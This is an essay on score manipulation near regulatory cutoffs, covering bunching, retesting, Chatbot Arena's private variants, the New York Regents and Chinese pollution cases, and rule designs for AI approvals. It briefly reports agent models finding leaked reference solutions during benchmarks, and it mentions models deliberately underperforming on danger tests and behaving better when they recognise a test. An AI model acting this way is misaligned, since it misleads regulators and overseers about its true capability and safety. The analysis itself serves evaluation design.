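Every cutoff gives somebody a reason to shift a number. Under a limit on pretraining loss, for example, a developer would want its model's loss to look worse than it is. The incentive is strongest for those who have only just missed the cutoff. If the requirement is 80 points, an applicant with 79 needs one more point, while an applicant with 60 needs 20 more for the same reward.

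### Which applicants have a reason to act

Suppose an applicant's score is $d$ points short of a requirement cutoff. Raising it by that much costs $c(d)$, and approval is worth $B$. The applicant gains by acting when

$$c(d) < B$$

The cost normally rises with $d$ and equals $B$ at some distance $d^*$. Only applicants closer than $d^*$ move their scores.

For example, suppose the cost is \$50,000 times $d^2$ and approval is worth \$2 million. Then $d^*$ is about 6.3 points. An applicant at 79 pays \$50,000 for something worth 40 times as much, while an applicant at 73 would have to pay \$2.45 million and so doesn't. If approval were worth only \$100,000, no applicant more than 1.4 points short would pay. As the reward grows, applicants further from the cutoff start to pay too.

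Applicants who raise their scores to pass have no reason to go much beyond the cutoff, since extra points bring no further benefit. This leaves too few scores just below the cutoff and too many just above it, a pattern called bunching. At a danger or coverage cutoff, developers instead try to score below the cutoff, so the excess is just below it and the shortage just above. $B$ is then the cost of the safeguards or duties that the developer avoids.

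The cost $c(d)$ includes money, work and the risk of getting caught. A small change is usually harder to notice than a large one, which is another reason $c(d)$ is low near the cutoff. It can be very low when applicants score themselves, for example when a Canadian department is one answer short of the 80 percent mitigation line.

In the model, applicants know their scores and can work out how far they are from the cutoff. They need not be selfish, because $B$ can be a benefit to somebody else, as it apparently was in the best-documented case, New York's school exams.

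### Four ways to raise a score

Developers can raise a score honestly, dishonestly, or in ways that are hard to classify. The table shows what each would mean for the tumour program that finds 89 percent of tumours and needs to find 90.

| Method | What the developer does | Tumours found in new patients | Score on new scans from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Fixes a fault that affects scans from old machines | More | Higher |
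| Training to the test | Tunes the program to the quirks of the hospital that supplied the test scans | About the same | Falls back |
| Selective reporting | Runs several tests and submits the best result | The same | Falls back |
| False reporting | Records ten missed tumours as found | The same | Falls back if someone else runs the test |

Only real improvement helps patients, but it is hard to distinguish from training to the test because the same work can be either one. Tuning the program to the machines at the hospital that supplied the scans is a real improvement if the program will be used only there. The regulator could not tell which it was from new scans taken at that hospital, and so has to know where the program will be used.

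A score can also be too high without anyone at the company trying to raise it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of two software-writing models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In all four agent benchmarks, a model could find the reference solution on the web or in old project files that the test designers had left in place. The developers removed the files, checked their runs with an automated judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating. If they hadn't checked, they could have reported an inflated score in good faith. A model may also itself perform below its ability, and if the cutoff marks dangerous capability, the low score would make the model look safer than it is.

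### Retesting until the score is high enough

Selective reporting takes no technical skill, only several attempts and a rule that lets the developer choose among them. Suppose a system needs 80 percent on a test of 200 questions, and its true pass rate is 78.5 percent. It should fail, but it gets at least 160 questions right about one time in three. If $p$ is the chance of passing once, the chance of passing at least once in $k$ fresh tests is

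$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With five attempts, that comes to about 87 percent.

| Fresh tests taken | True rate 75% | True rate 78.5% | True rate 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 34% | 80% |
| 2 | 11% | 56% | 96% |
| 3 | 16% | 71% | 99% |
| 5 | 26% | 87% | over 99% |
| 10 | 45% | 98% | over 99% |

Allowing five attempts raises the chance of approval by 53 percentage points for the system at 78.5 and by about 20 for the other two, so retesting also favours cases close to the cutoff. Regulators allow retests because a system that deserves approval can fail its first test, which happens one time in five in the last column.

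If the system at 78.5 is tested five times, its best score will be 81.9 on average. A regulator who sees only that score would think the system was comfortably above the cutoff. A guard band reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the band gives a system exactly at the cutoff a 5 percent chance of approval on each test, five tests give it a 23 percent chance of being approved at least once.

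At a danger cutoff, where a lower score indicates less danger, the developer would pick the lowest score from several tests. If a model's true rate is 83, the chance of getting at least one score below 80 rises from about 11 percent with one test to about 44 percent with five.

These figures apply only if each attempt uses new questions, since repeating the same 200 questions varies only the model's answers. But the developer can also test five slightly different versions of a model and submit the one that happened to do best. Companies have privately tested many versions on the best-known public ranking of chatbots.

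### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores, such that a model with score $R_A$ beats one with score $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 17-point lead wins about 52 percent of the time. The site has no fixed cutoff, but first place works like one because a company can advertise the top model but gets little attention for the fourth.

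*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and were able to publish just the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

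Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Chance easily explains the gap between the identical copies, as Arena pointed out, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. This doesn't undermine the experiment, which was meant to show that chance alone can move a model several places. But testing two copies can't show how much a company gains by choosing among 27.

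The dispute over that gain is easier to follow with a formula. If $N$ variants have scores that vary around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best one exceeds the average by

$$a_N\,\sigma$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.5 for ten variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues give two results from simulations, about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 points for 20. (The difference may come from a revision, since Arena had objected to the first version.) Those gains imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only 5.

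In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena correctly objected that the researchers' result depended entirely on the spread they had assumed. But Arena simulated identical submissions, so its own estimate includes only luck, while real variants also differ in how much voters like them. Arena regards picking the most popular variant as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

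Arena's argument depends on voters preferring the model that is more useful in general, and the Llama 4 release gives reason to doubt that they do. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, one version of a Llama 4 model reached second place with long, expressive answers full of emojis. Meta's public version was much more concise. Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, but many users assumed that the ranking applied to the model they could download.

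Singh and colleagues also found signs that companies could train models specifically to score well on Arena. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all of Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The training did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't carry over directly to human votes because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

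Neither side is neutral, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the ranking, and Arena was defending its main product. Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its rules on private testing in March 2024, that all providers could test under them, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. The count of private variants seems reliable, but the benefit to Meta is unknown because the researchers didn't have the variants' final scores.

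Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* marks a score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, since the new voters don't know which variant was lucky. If a company has opened a model early on the site and wants it ranked at launch, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or withhold the score.

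Arena still lets companies test several private variants and sends them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Without those changes, a company can use the site to find the variant that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate.

### How to detect bunching

Outsiders rarely see the results that an applicant discarded. But if they have the published scores of many applicants, they can look for the pattern that manipulation leaves around a cutoff, with too few scores that barely fail and too many that barely pass.

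The analyst starts with a histogram, which counts how many cases have each score. The analyst then estimates what the histogram would have looked like without the cutoff by fitting a smooth curve that leaves out the scores near the cutoff, because manipulation may have changed them. In this invented example, the cutoff is 80.

| Score | Cases expected from the smooth curve | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|
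| 77 | 41 | 41 |
| 78 | 40 | 29 |
| 79 | 39 | 20 |
| 80 | 38 | 60 |
| 81 | 37 | 45 |
| 82 | 36 | 36 |

Scores of 78 and 79 have 30 fewer cases than expected, and scores of 80 and 81 have 30 more. These extra cases are called the excess mass. If they all came from just below the cutoff, applicants or examiners raised 38 percent of the scores that would otherwise have been 78 or 79 (30 of 79 cases). The method estimates how many scores were raised, but not which ones, so any one of the 60 applicants at 80 may have earned that score.

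An economist's test from 2008 asks the narrower question of whether the distribution jumps at the cutoff. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*, begins with a very fine histogram in which no bar spans the cutoff. He then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and compares the heights at which the two curves reach it:

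$$\theta = \ln f^+ - \ln f^-$$

Here $f^+$ is the height just above the cutoff and $f^-$ the height just below it. Without a jump, $\theta$ is zero. If the curve is three times as high above the cutoff as below it, $\theta$ is about 1.1. The standard error is approximately

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{24}{5}\left(\frac{1}{m^+}+\frac{1}{m^-}\right)}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are roughly the numbers of cases on each side that are close enough to count. A jump of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be chance. In McCrary's simulations with no manipulation, the test raised a false alarm about 4 to 7 percent of the time, even with as few as 1,000 cases in total.

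McCrary applied the test to popular elections to the US House of Representatives and to representatives' votes on bills. The elections showed no jump at 50 percent, as one would expect when thousands of voters can't coordinate and officials count the ballots properly. The votes on bills showed a strong jump, with far more narrow passes than narrow defeats. Representatives vote in public and can trade favours, and party leaders have little reason to hold a vote they expect to lose.

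The test misses some manipulation. If teachers raise some scores above a cutoff and lower an equal number below it, the changes cancel out and leave no jump. A city that subtracts the same amount from every pollution reading shifts the whole distribution without creating a jump.

### Regents exams in New York

New York State's high school students take the Regents exams in five core subjects and need certain scores to graduate. The most important cutoffs were 55 for a basic diploma and 65 for a standard one. Until 2012, teachers at a student's own school marked the exams. They had to mark maths and science papers again if the first score was between 60 and 64.

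Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.63 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs and compared it with the actual counts. Unlike most analysts, they knew in advance from the marking rules which scores teachers could easily change.

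Teachers had raised about 44 percent of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or roughly 6 percent of all the exams. They did this throughout the city, raising 24 percent of such scores at the 10th-percentile school and 56 percent at the 90th-percentile school.

Two reforms provide the strongest evidence that teachers caused the pattern. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that were just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking, and the remaining manipulation disappeared. Tests for younger pupils in the city, which the state marked centrally, had shown no jump at their cutoffs.

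The details partly fit the incentive model. In English, one extra mark on an essay usually added about four points to the final score. A student at 61 therefore needed one extra mark to reach 65, while a student at 60 needed two, and teachers seem to have raised scores of 60 much less often. In maths and science, where teachers could add single points, they raised scores from 60 to 64 about equally often rather than favouring those closest to the cutoff, presumably because every paper in that range was due for a second marking anyway and adding four points took little more effort than adding one.

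Teachers' own rewards explain little of the manipulation. In schools that took part in an experiment that paid bonuses partly for good Regents results, teachers raised 41 percent of scores just below a cutoff, compared with 44 percent in schools without bonuses. Manipulation was also common before the state and the city began to judge schools by these results. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

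Raising a student's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced their chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because students who should have repeated the basic material moved on without learning it. An AI developer who gets approval despite a near miss could likewise lose the pressure to fix what was wrong, though nobody has measured that.

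### Blue-sky days in China

In the 2000s, China's central government judged city officials partly by how many "blue-sky days" their cities had, meaning days when an air pollution index was at or below 100. The cities reported their own readings. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automated monitoring got the full 20 points for air quality if at least 85 percent of its days qualified. Below that, each extra blue-sky day in a year was worth about a tenth of a point.

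In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) applied McCrary's test, city by city, to confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They tested the readings for PM10, the fine dust responsible for most of the bad days. About half of the cities had significantly more days just on the clean side of the cutoff than just on the dirty side. An earlier version of the paper reports 61 such cities, compared with the five or six expected by chance, and 50 without a significant jump.

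Ghanem and Zhang found no similar evidence of manipulation in the readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. These gases rarely kept a day from counting as a blue-sky day, so officials had little to gain by changing the figures.

Some of the manipulation may have been selective reporting rather than fabrication. A city needed only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings to calculate a daily average, so it could drop the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Suppose the limit is 150 micrograms per cubic metre, and the air contains 120 for half the day and 200 for the other half. The true average is 160, but dropping six of the dirtier hours lowers it to 147.

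Suspicious reports were more common on days with good visibility and little wind. Residents are less likely to doubt a good reading on a clear day. In terms of the model, the lower risk of discovery made cheating more attractive.

Cities could also actually reduce pollution, for example by closing factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would produce more days below the cutoff but no sudden jump at it, because officials can't control the weather. A city that aims for 145 will sometimes get 140 and sometimes 155. This argument is plausible for air, and the researchers rely on it to treat a jump as a warning sign. They still describe their results as suggestive because they had no independent measurements to check against.

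The jump doesn't show how many days the cities manipulated. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that Beijing had manipulated 4 to 16.8 percent of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. Out of 250 reported days, that would be 10 to 42.

### Bunching without dishonesty

Bunching can have innocent causes, which researchers have to rule out before they accuse anyone. For example, when students who fail an exam can retake it until they pass, fewer scores fall just below the cutoff even if every examiner is honest. Dee and colleagues therefore counted only each student's first attempt.

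The formula used to calculate a score can also produce a jump at a cutoff. The Chinese pollution index converts readings with a formula whose slope changes at certain points. For sulphur dioxide, this alone makes index values just above 100 about three times as common as values just below it, even if the city reports every reading accurately. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the underlying readings.

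Rounding has a similar effect, since many cutoffs are round numbers and people like to report round numbers. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) looks for signs that researchers pushed their results past the usual cutoff for statistical significance. With rounded figures, a test for a jump gave strongly significant results in engineering and medicine, but both results disappeared after a correction for rounding.

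The shape of an excess of results past a cutoff can sometimes help identify its cause. If people push results just past the cutoff, the excess should fade further out. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) instead reports an increase that continues well beyond the significance cutoff. That fits less well with researchers nudging borderline results, although it doesn't rule out other kinds of selection.

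For AI approvals, the most likely innocent cause of a shortage of scores just below the cutoff is that developers test their own systems first. If those who expect to fail don't apply, the regulator will see few near misses, much as few bills are narrowly defeated in the House.

### Whether the method works for AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested for bunching at a training compute cutoff or at the capability cutoffs of AI companies. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that developers might hold down their training compute and improve a model by other methods, or limit the biological data in a model to avoid a stricter American cutoff for biological models, which was then $10^{23}$ operations. Cohere, which would have to comply with such rules, offered these as arguments and had no data on whether any developer had done either.

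The main obstacle is the small number of models. Kumar and Manning's forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), cites estimates that about 30 public models had used more than $10^{25}$ operations by April 2025, and only two had used more than $10^{26}$. If an analyst has 30 models close to a cutoff, with 24 just below it and 6 just above, the distribution is four times as high below the cutoff, so $\theta$ is about −1.4. But the standard error is 1.0, so even a fourfold difference could be chance. The analyst would need roughly 170 models near the cutoff to have a 50% chance of detecting a twofold difference.

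The number of models above the cutoffs will grow, with a median forecast for the end of 2028 of 165 above $10^{25}$ and 81 above $10^{26}$. But most of them won't be close to either cutoff, and a cutoff near the frontier has few models above it because few companies can afford to train them. Training compute also grows so quickly that the smooth curve for one year would be wrong for the next.

Compute figures are also too uncertain. Companies often keep them private, and the outside estimate for one group of Claude models fell by a factor of four after Anthropic's disclosure. Errors that large would spread a sharp jump over too wide a range for it to be visible. They could also create a false jump if estimators tend to settle on round figures such as $10^{25}$. Even developers with complete records may count compute differently, for example when a system combines several separately trained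 models.

A real jump would also be harder to interpret than one in the Chinese data. Officials can't set the day's pollution exactly, but a developer can decide to stop training at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. It could then report the true figure and break no rule. Bunching at a compute cutoff would therefore show that developers respond to the cutoff, but not that anyone lied.

Researchers have had more success where many models face the same informal cutoffs. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) examines models that predict illness or other health outcomes, some using machine learning and others older statistics. Researchers often describe such a model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin toss scores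 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Published guides use cutoffs of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for calling a model "good" or "excellent", but these cutoffs have no scientific basis.

White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUC values from the summaries of medical papers, including values from confidence intervals. They plotted the main estimates in steps of 0.01 and compared them with a smooth curve. They found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortages below these cutoffs. They left out values with only one decimal place to avoid rounding effects.

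The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that doesn't select papers for impact or novelty. This suggests that researchers caused it, rather than journals rejecting papers with lower scores. White and colleagues list ways researchers could produce it, such as dropping patients who are hard to predict, trying many models and reporting the best, or choosing a favourable random split of the data. They add that some researchers may believe they are following standard practice.

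This is the closest existing evidence for bunching in AI scores, but it comes from journal papers rather than product approvals. If researchers will adjust an analysis so they can call a model "excellent", a developer seeking approval has at least as much reason to do the same. But regulators usually check more than journals do, so there could be more or less manipulation in approvals than in papers.

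A single AI system provides no distribution of scores to examine, but an auditor can check whether its reported figures are possible. A developer who claims to have found 87 percent of 20 tumours has made a mistake or invented the number, because 17 out of 20 is 85 percent and 18 is 90. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that makes more elaborate checks by comparing several reported scores with each other. Its developers had earlier used similar methods to find systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on detecting blood vessels in retinal images. These checks would not catch a developer who took five tests and accurately reported only the best result.

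## Rules that reduce the gain from manipulation

If a developer runs five tests and reports only the best result, an auditor has no false figure to find. But the regulator can change the rule that gave the developer a reason to hide the other four. A developer gains from manipulation when approval is worth more than the effort and risk involved, so a rule can reduce manipulation by shrinking the reward for crossing the cutoff or by making each extra point harder to fake.

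### Duties that rise gradually

Suppose again that inflating a score by $d$ points costs \$50,000 times $d^2$ and approval is worth \$2 million. With a single cutoff at 80, every applicant up to 6.3 points short inflates its score enough to pass. If the benefit instead rises evenly from zero at 70 to \$2 million at 90, each point is worth \$100,000. An applicant between those scores does best by adding one point, because a second would cost another \$150,000 and gain only \$100,000.

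The regulator could reduce the share of scans that a radiologist must also read as the tumour program's score rises, from all scans at 85 percent to a tenth at 95 percent.

A slope leads more applicants to inflate their scores a little, including some at 85 who had no reason to do so before. The regulator also has to answer some requests with a yes or no, such as a request to let anyone download a model, because the developer can't take the model back afterward.

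Replacing one cutoff with a gradual scale can also fail to reduce the gain from manipulation if another cutoff remains. For example, Canada could replace its all-or-nothing deduction for mitigation with one that grows evenly to 15 percent. A single point would still move the project with a raw score of 58 percent down to Level II, though it would be the 71st mitigation point instead of the 62nd, because the levels themselves would still have sharp boundaries.

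### How much weight to give a score that developers can inflate

If every applicant added exactly one point, the regulator could subtract it again. The difficulty is that some applicants are better at gaming than others. In the model of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a decision-maker sees the score

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $\eta$ is the score without gaming, $\gamma$ the applicant's gaming ability, $m$ how easy the score is to manipulate and $\beta$ the weight that the decision-maker gives the score. A high score can come from a good system or a skilled gamer, and a larger $\beta$ makes the two harder to tell apart.

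In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a decision-maker who overlooks gaming uses a weight of 1. She lowers the weight after seeing how applicants respond. They respond again, and she keeps adjusting until the weight settles at 0.7. The best weight is about 0.6.

Setting $m$ to about 0.935, with $\eta$ and $\gamma$ uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1, reproduces this illustration. The average squared error is then 1 if the decision-maker ignores the score, 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from the first reduction in the weight, from 1 to 0.7, which takes gaming into account.

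The last improvement, from lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6, is also hard to keep. At 0.6, applicants manipulate their scores less, so the scores become more reliable and the data seem to justify a weight of 0.75. A regulator who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the data ends up back at 0.7, which is why Frankel and Kartik's result requires a decision-maker who can commit to a weight in advance.

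The result also assumes that the decision can vary continuously, that the decision-maker cares only about accuracy, and that gaming never improves the product. A yes-or-no approval doesn't fit the first assumption. If developers can also respond by improving their systems, a lower weight gives them less reason to do so. The result is most useful when a regulator combines several kinds of evidence. The regulator should then give less weight to results that the developer could easily have inflated than to equally precise results from an outside tester.

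### A pass mark above the real standard

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) treats approval as a yes-or-no decision. An applicant can secretly make its system look better than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. One example is the "defeat device", which makes a car run cleaner during an emissions test than on the road. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would have a similar effect.

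They find that the best test sets its pass mark above the regulator's true standard. Suppose true scores run from 60 to 100, the regulator wants to approve systems that score 80 or above, and faking one point costs a tenth of what approval is worth. The best pass mark is then 90, and the chance of approval falls by 10 percentage points for each point below that, reaching zero at 80.

An applicant at 79 would have to fake 11 points to reach 90, which costs more than approval is worth, so it stays honest and the regulator refuses it. An applicant at 85 can accept a 50 percent chance of approval or spend half the value of approval on faking a 90. These options are worth the same to it, and by assumption it fakes the score. All the applicants between 80 and 90 therefore lie, but the regulator still approves every system that deserves it and no others.

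If faking a point costs less, only 4 percent of the value of approval, even a pass mark of 100 doesn't deter everyone. To keep an applicant at 79 from faking a perfect score, the regulator then has to give it a 16 percent chance of approval for its honest score.

No health regulator could defend approving a substandard tumour program by lottery. The rule also treats equally good developers unequally, since an honest one with a score of 85 fails half the time while one who falsifies the score passes. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that rules that give nobody a reason to falsify scores "level the playing field".

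Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that one large lie costs no more than several small ones that add up to it. This assumption fits a cheating device that a company installs once, but it doesn't fit the \$50,000 example, where the cost grows with the square of the distance. The regulator also needs to know roughly how much faking costs, which nobody has measured for AI tests.

Still, under this model, regulators have a reason for a safety margin besides measurement error. They can shrink a guard band for measurement error as the test gets longer, but they should keep a margin against faking until faking becomes harder.

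Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification helps most when falsification is easy. If falsification takes no effort or money, the regulator can learn from the test only by detecting it. The regulator can then discount a score according to how much falsification it finds, but the test must have more than two possible results. In AI testing, a check for leaked questions could detect falsification. A score of 84 with signs of leakage might lead to a new test, while the same score without them would lead to approval.

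### Several tests instead of one

A developer who has to pass several tests can't succeed by gaming only the easiest. Suppose approval requires 80 percent on each of three 200-question tests of different skills. A system with a true rate of 78.5 percent on all three passes one test about 34 percent of the time, but all three only 4 percent of the time. But a system with a true rate of 82 percent, which deserves approval, passes all three only 51 percent of the time.

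If the regulator averages the three results instead, the weaker system passes about 20 percent of the time and the better one about 91 percent. But the developer can then add three points to whichever test is easiest to game and raise the average by one point. A sensible compromise is to require an average of at least 80 and a lower minimum, such as 75, on each test.

More tests don't help much if they share a weakness. Three benchmarks that draw their questions from the same public websites could leak together.

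### Hidden questions and hidden criteria

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for keeping criteria secret to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. The criteria for the *U.S. News* law school rankings are public, and some American schools tried to climb the rankings by cutting the number of full-time students, which raised their median test scores, or by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

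Ederer and colleagues model a worker who divides effort between two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The employer wants balanced effort. If pay depends on the two results in a known, linear way, the employer can't ensure that the worker puts effort into both tasks regardless of which is easier, even by offering a menu of contracts. The employer can instead choose at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and reveal the choice only after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then spread effort across both tasks as insurance.

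The employer also has to pay the worker for bearing that risk, so secrecy isn't always worthwhile. A transparent contract is better if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance.

AI companies see risk differently from such a worker. A start-up with one product may fear a refusal, while a large company with twenty products can take the chance, so hidden criteria would put more pressure on the start-up. A pass mark can also make gambling attractive. Suppose approval is worth \$1.5 million, preparing a program for scans from new machines costs \$200,000, and preparing it for scans from old machines as well costs another \$1 million. If the regulator tosses a coin to decide which scans to use, a developer that doesn't mind risk expects to gain \$550,000 by preparing only for the new machines and \$300,000 by preparing for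 both. Full preparation becomes the better option only if the regulator chooses the old machines more than two thirds of the time.

A regulator can usually avoid this problem by testing on both kinds of scan, since running a program on another thousand images costs little. Keeping the choice of topic secret makes more sense for expensive tests, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

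The regulator can publish the criteria but keep the test questions secret. For example, it can announce that a program must find 90 percent of tumours on scans from both kinds of machine, without releasing the scans. Developers then know what to aim for but can't easily train to the test. However, if a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every question as it arrives, so the regulator has to replace the questions regularly or run the model on its own computers.

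New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, and a difference of two points would decide many close cases. Testers can correct for this by including some old questions in the new test, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

### Logged attempts and complete reporting

Limiting the number of attempts works best if the regulator also includes failed attempts in the score. Suppose developers may take a 200-question test three times, and the regulator wants a system whose true rate of correct answers is exactly at the 80 percent cutoff to have at most a 5 percent chance of approval across the three attempts. If only the best score counts, the pass mark has to be about 86.1 percent. If the regulator combines all 600 answers, a pass mark of about 82.8 percent meets the same 5 percent limit. A system with a true rate of 85 percent would then pass about 94 percent of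 the time, compared with about two thirds of the time under the best-score rule.

Combining the answers makes sense only if the system stays the same. After a real repair, the old failures are weak evidence about the new version, but a developer could also make a trivial change just to get the earlier failures disregarded. So the regulator needs a rule for what counts as a new system, and the developer can try to game that rule too.

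A limit on official attempts doesn't stop a developer from practising in private. The regulator could require developers to report every run of certain tests, including runs on versions they later dropped. The main drawback is that developers may stop running tests whose results could hurt them. This matters most at a danger cutoff, where the public needs developers to look for dangers. The regulator should therefore also require developers to run the listed tests. It should exempt routine checks that engineers run during development, because reports on all of them would make the important results hard to find.

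*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models a decision-maker who keeps testing an applicant until she accepts or rejects it, while a bad applicant can pay to imitate a good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively she can test. If she can commit to a plan in advance, she keeps the test the same throughout, even when she is nearly certain whether the applicant is good or bad. This suggests that a regulator who grants conditional approval should fix the tests for the probation period at the start and not relax them after a few good results.

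### Extra checks close to the cutoff

Manipulation takes the least effort near the cutoff, so a regulator with few inspectors might have them check scores there. In New York, schools re-marked only exams that had narrowly failed, which gave their own teachers an opportunity to add points. A better rule would have outsiders re-mark scores on both sides of the cutoff.

Even then, applicants may aim for a score just above the range that gets extra checks. Suppose the regulator checks every score from 80 to 82 and catches half of the inflated ones, and anyone it catches loses the approval and pays a \$1 million fine. With the costs from the earlier example, an applicant at 79 expects to gain \$450,000 by faking an 80. Faking an 83, which nobody checks, would gain it \$1.2 million after the \$800,000 cost, so the bunching would move from 80 to 83.

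The regulator can reduce the gain from manipulating scores by letting the chance of a check fall gradually, but never to zero, as scores move away from the cutoff. It can publish those chances as long as it doesn't reveal which applicants it will check.

### Regular revision of the number

A fixed cutoff becomes outdated as developers find ways around it or as technology changes what the number means, as happened with training compute. The simplest fix is to revise it, but frequent revision creates uncertainty for developers. It can also lead a regulator to put too much weight on the score, as happens in Frankel and Kartik's model when the decision-maker adjusts the rule after every round of data.

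Developers may also hold back if they expect a good result this year to mean a higher requirement next year.

A regulator can avoid much of this by deciding in advance when and how it will revise a cutoff. For example, it could review a compute cutoff every January using the previous year's measured efficiency gains, and apply the new number only to training runs that start at least six months later. It would still need an emergency power for sudden changes, and developers would have reason to worry about how often it used that power.

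### Secrecy, discretion and the right to appeal

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives a way to compare a fixed cutoff with official discretion. A rule, such as a speed limit, is defined before anyone acts, whereas an official or a court decides afterwards what a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", required. Writing a rule usually takes more work than writing a standard, but a rule is easier to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

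Detailed rules are therefore more worthwhile when they apply often. If a detailed rule costs \$2 million more to write than a standard but saves \$50,000 in advice and argument per case, it recovers the extra cost after 40 cases. A medical regulator may get that many similar applications in a year. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a detailed rule for those models could be obsolete before the 40th case. This supports precise cutoffs for routine products and more judgement for the most capable models.

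Kaplow treats when a law's content is decided as separate from how simple or complex the law is. By this reasoning, a secret cutoff is a poor choice, because the regulator does the work of writing a rule in advance but developers still can't use it to plan.

Ederer and colleagues also mention the argument that vague standards make it harder for people to comply with the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. But officials can apply a vague standard unequally. New York's schools differed widely in how often they raised scores just below a cutoff, so a student's chance of graduating depended partly on the school.

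A developer can't show that an official made a mistake without knowing what the official was looking for, so regulators should publish the cutoff, the skills they test, the scoring method and the number of attempts, and keep only the questions secret. An appeal body could inspect the questions in confidence and order a second test with new ones if it finds a fault. Once the regulator stops using the questions, it could publish them so that outsiders can judge whether past tests were fair. Until then, a refused developer would have to trust the appeal body, which is a disadvantage compared with a fully open test.

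### What experts want

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the results in 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Scores range from −2 (everyone strongly disagreed) to 2 (everyone strongly agreed).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
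| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within limits | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should verify results | 1.28 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State actors should verify results | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify results | 0.79 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
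| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts also agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (average 1.20), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They were less sure that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. The average was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

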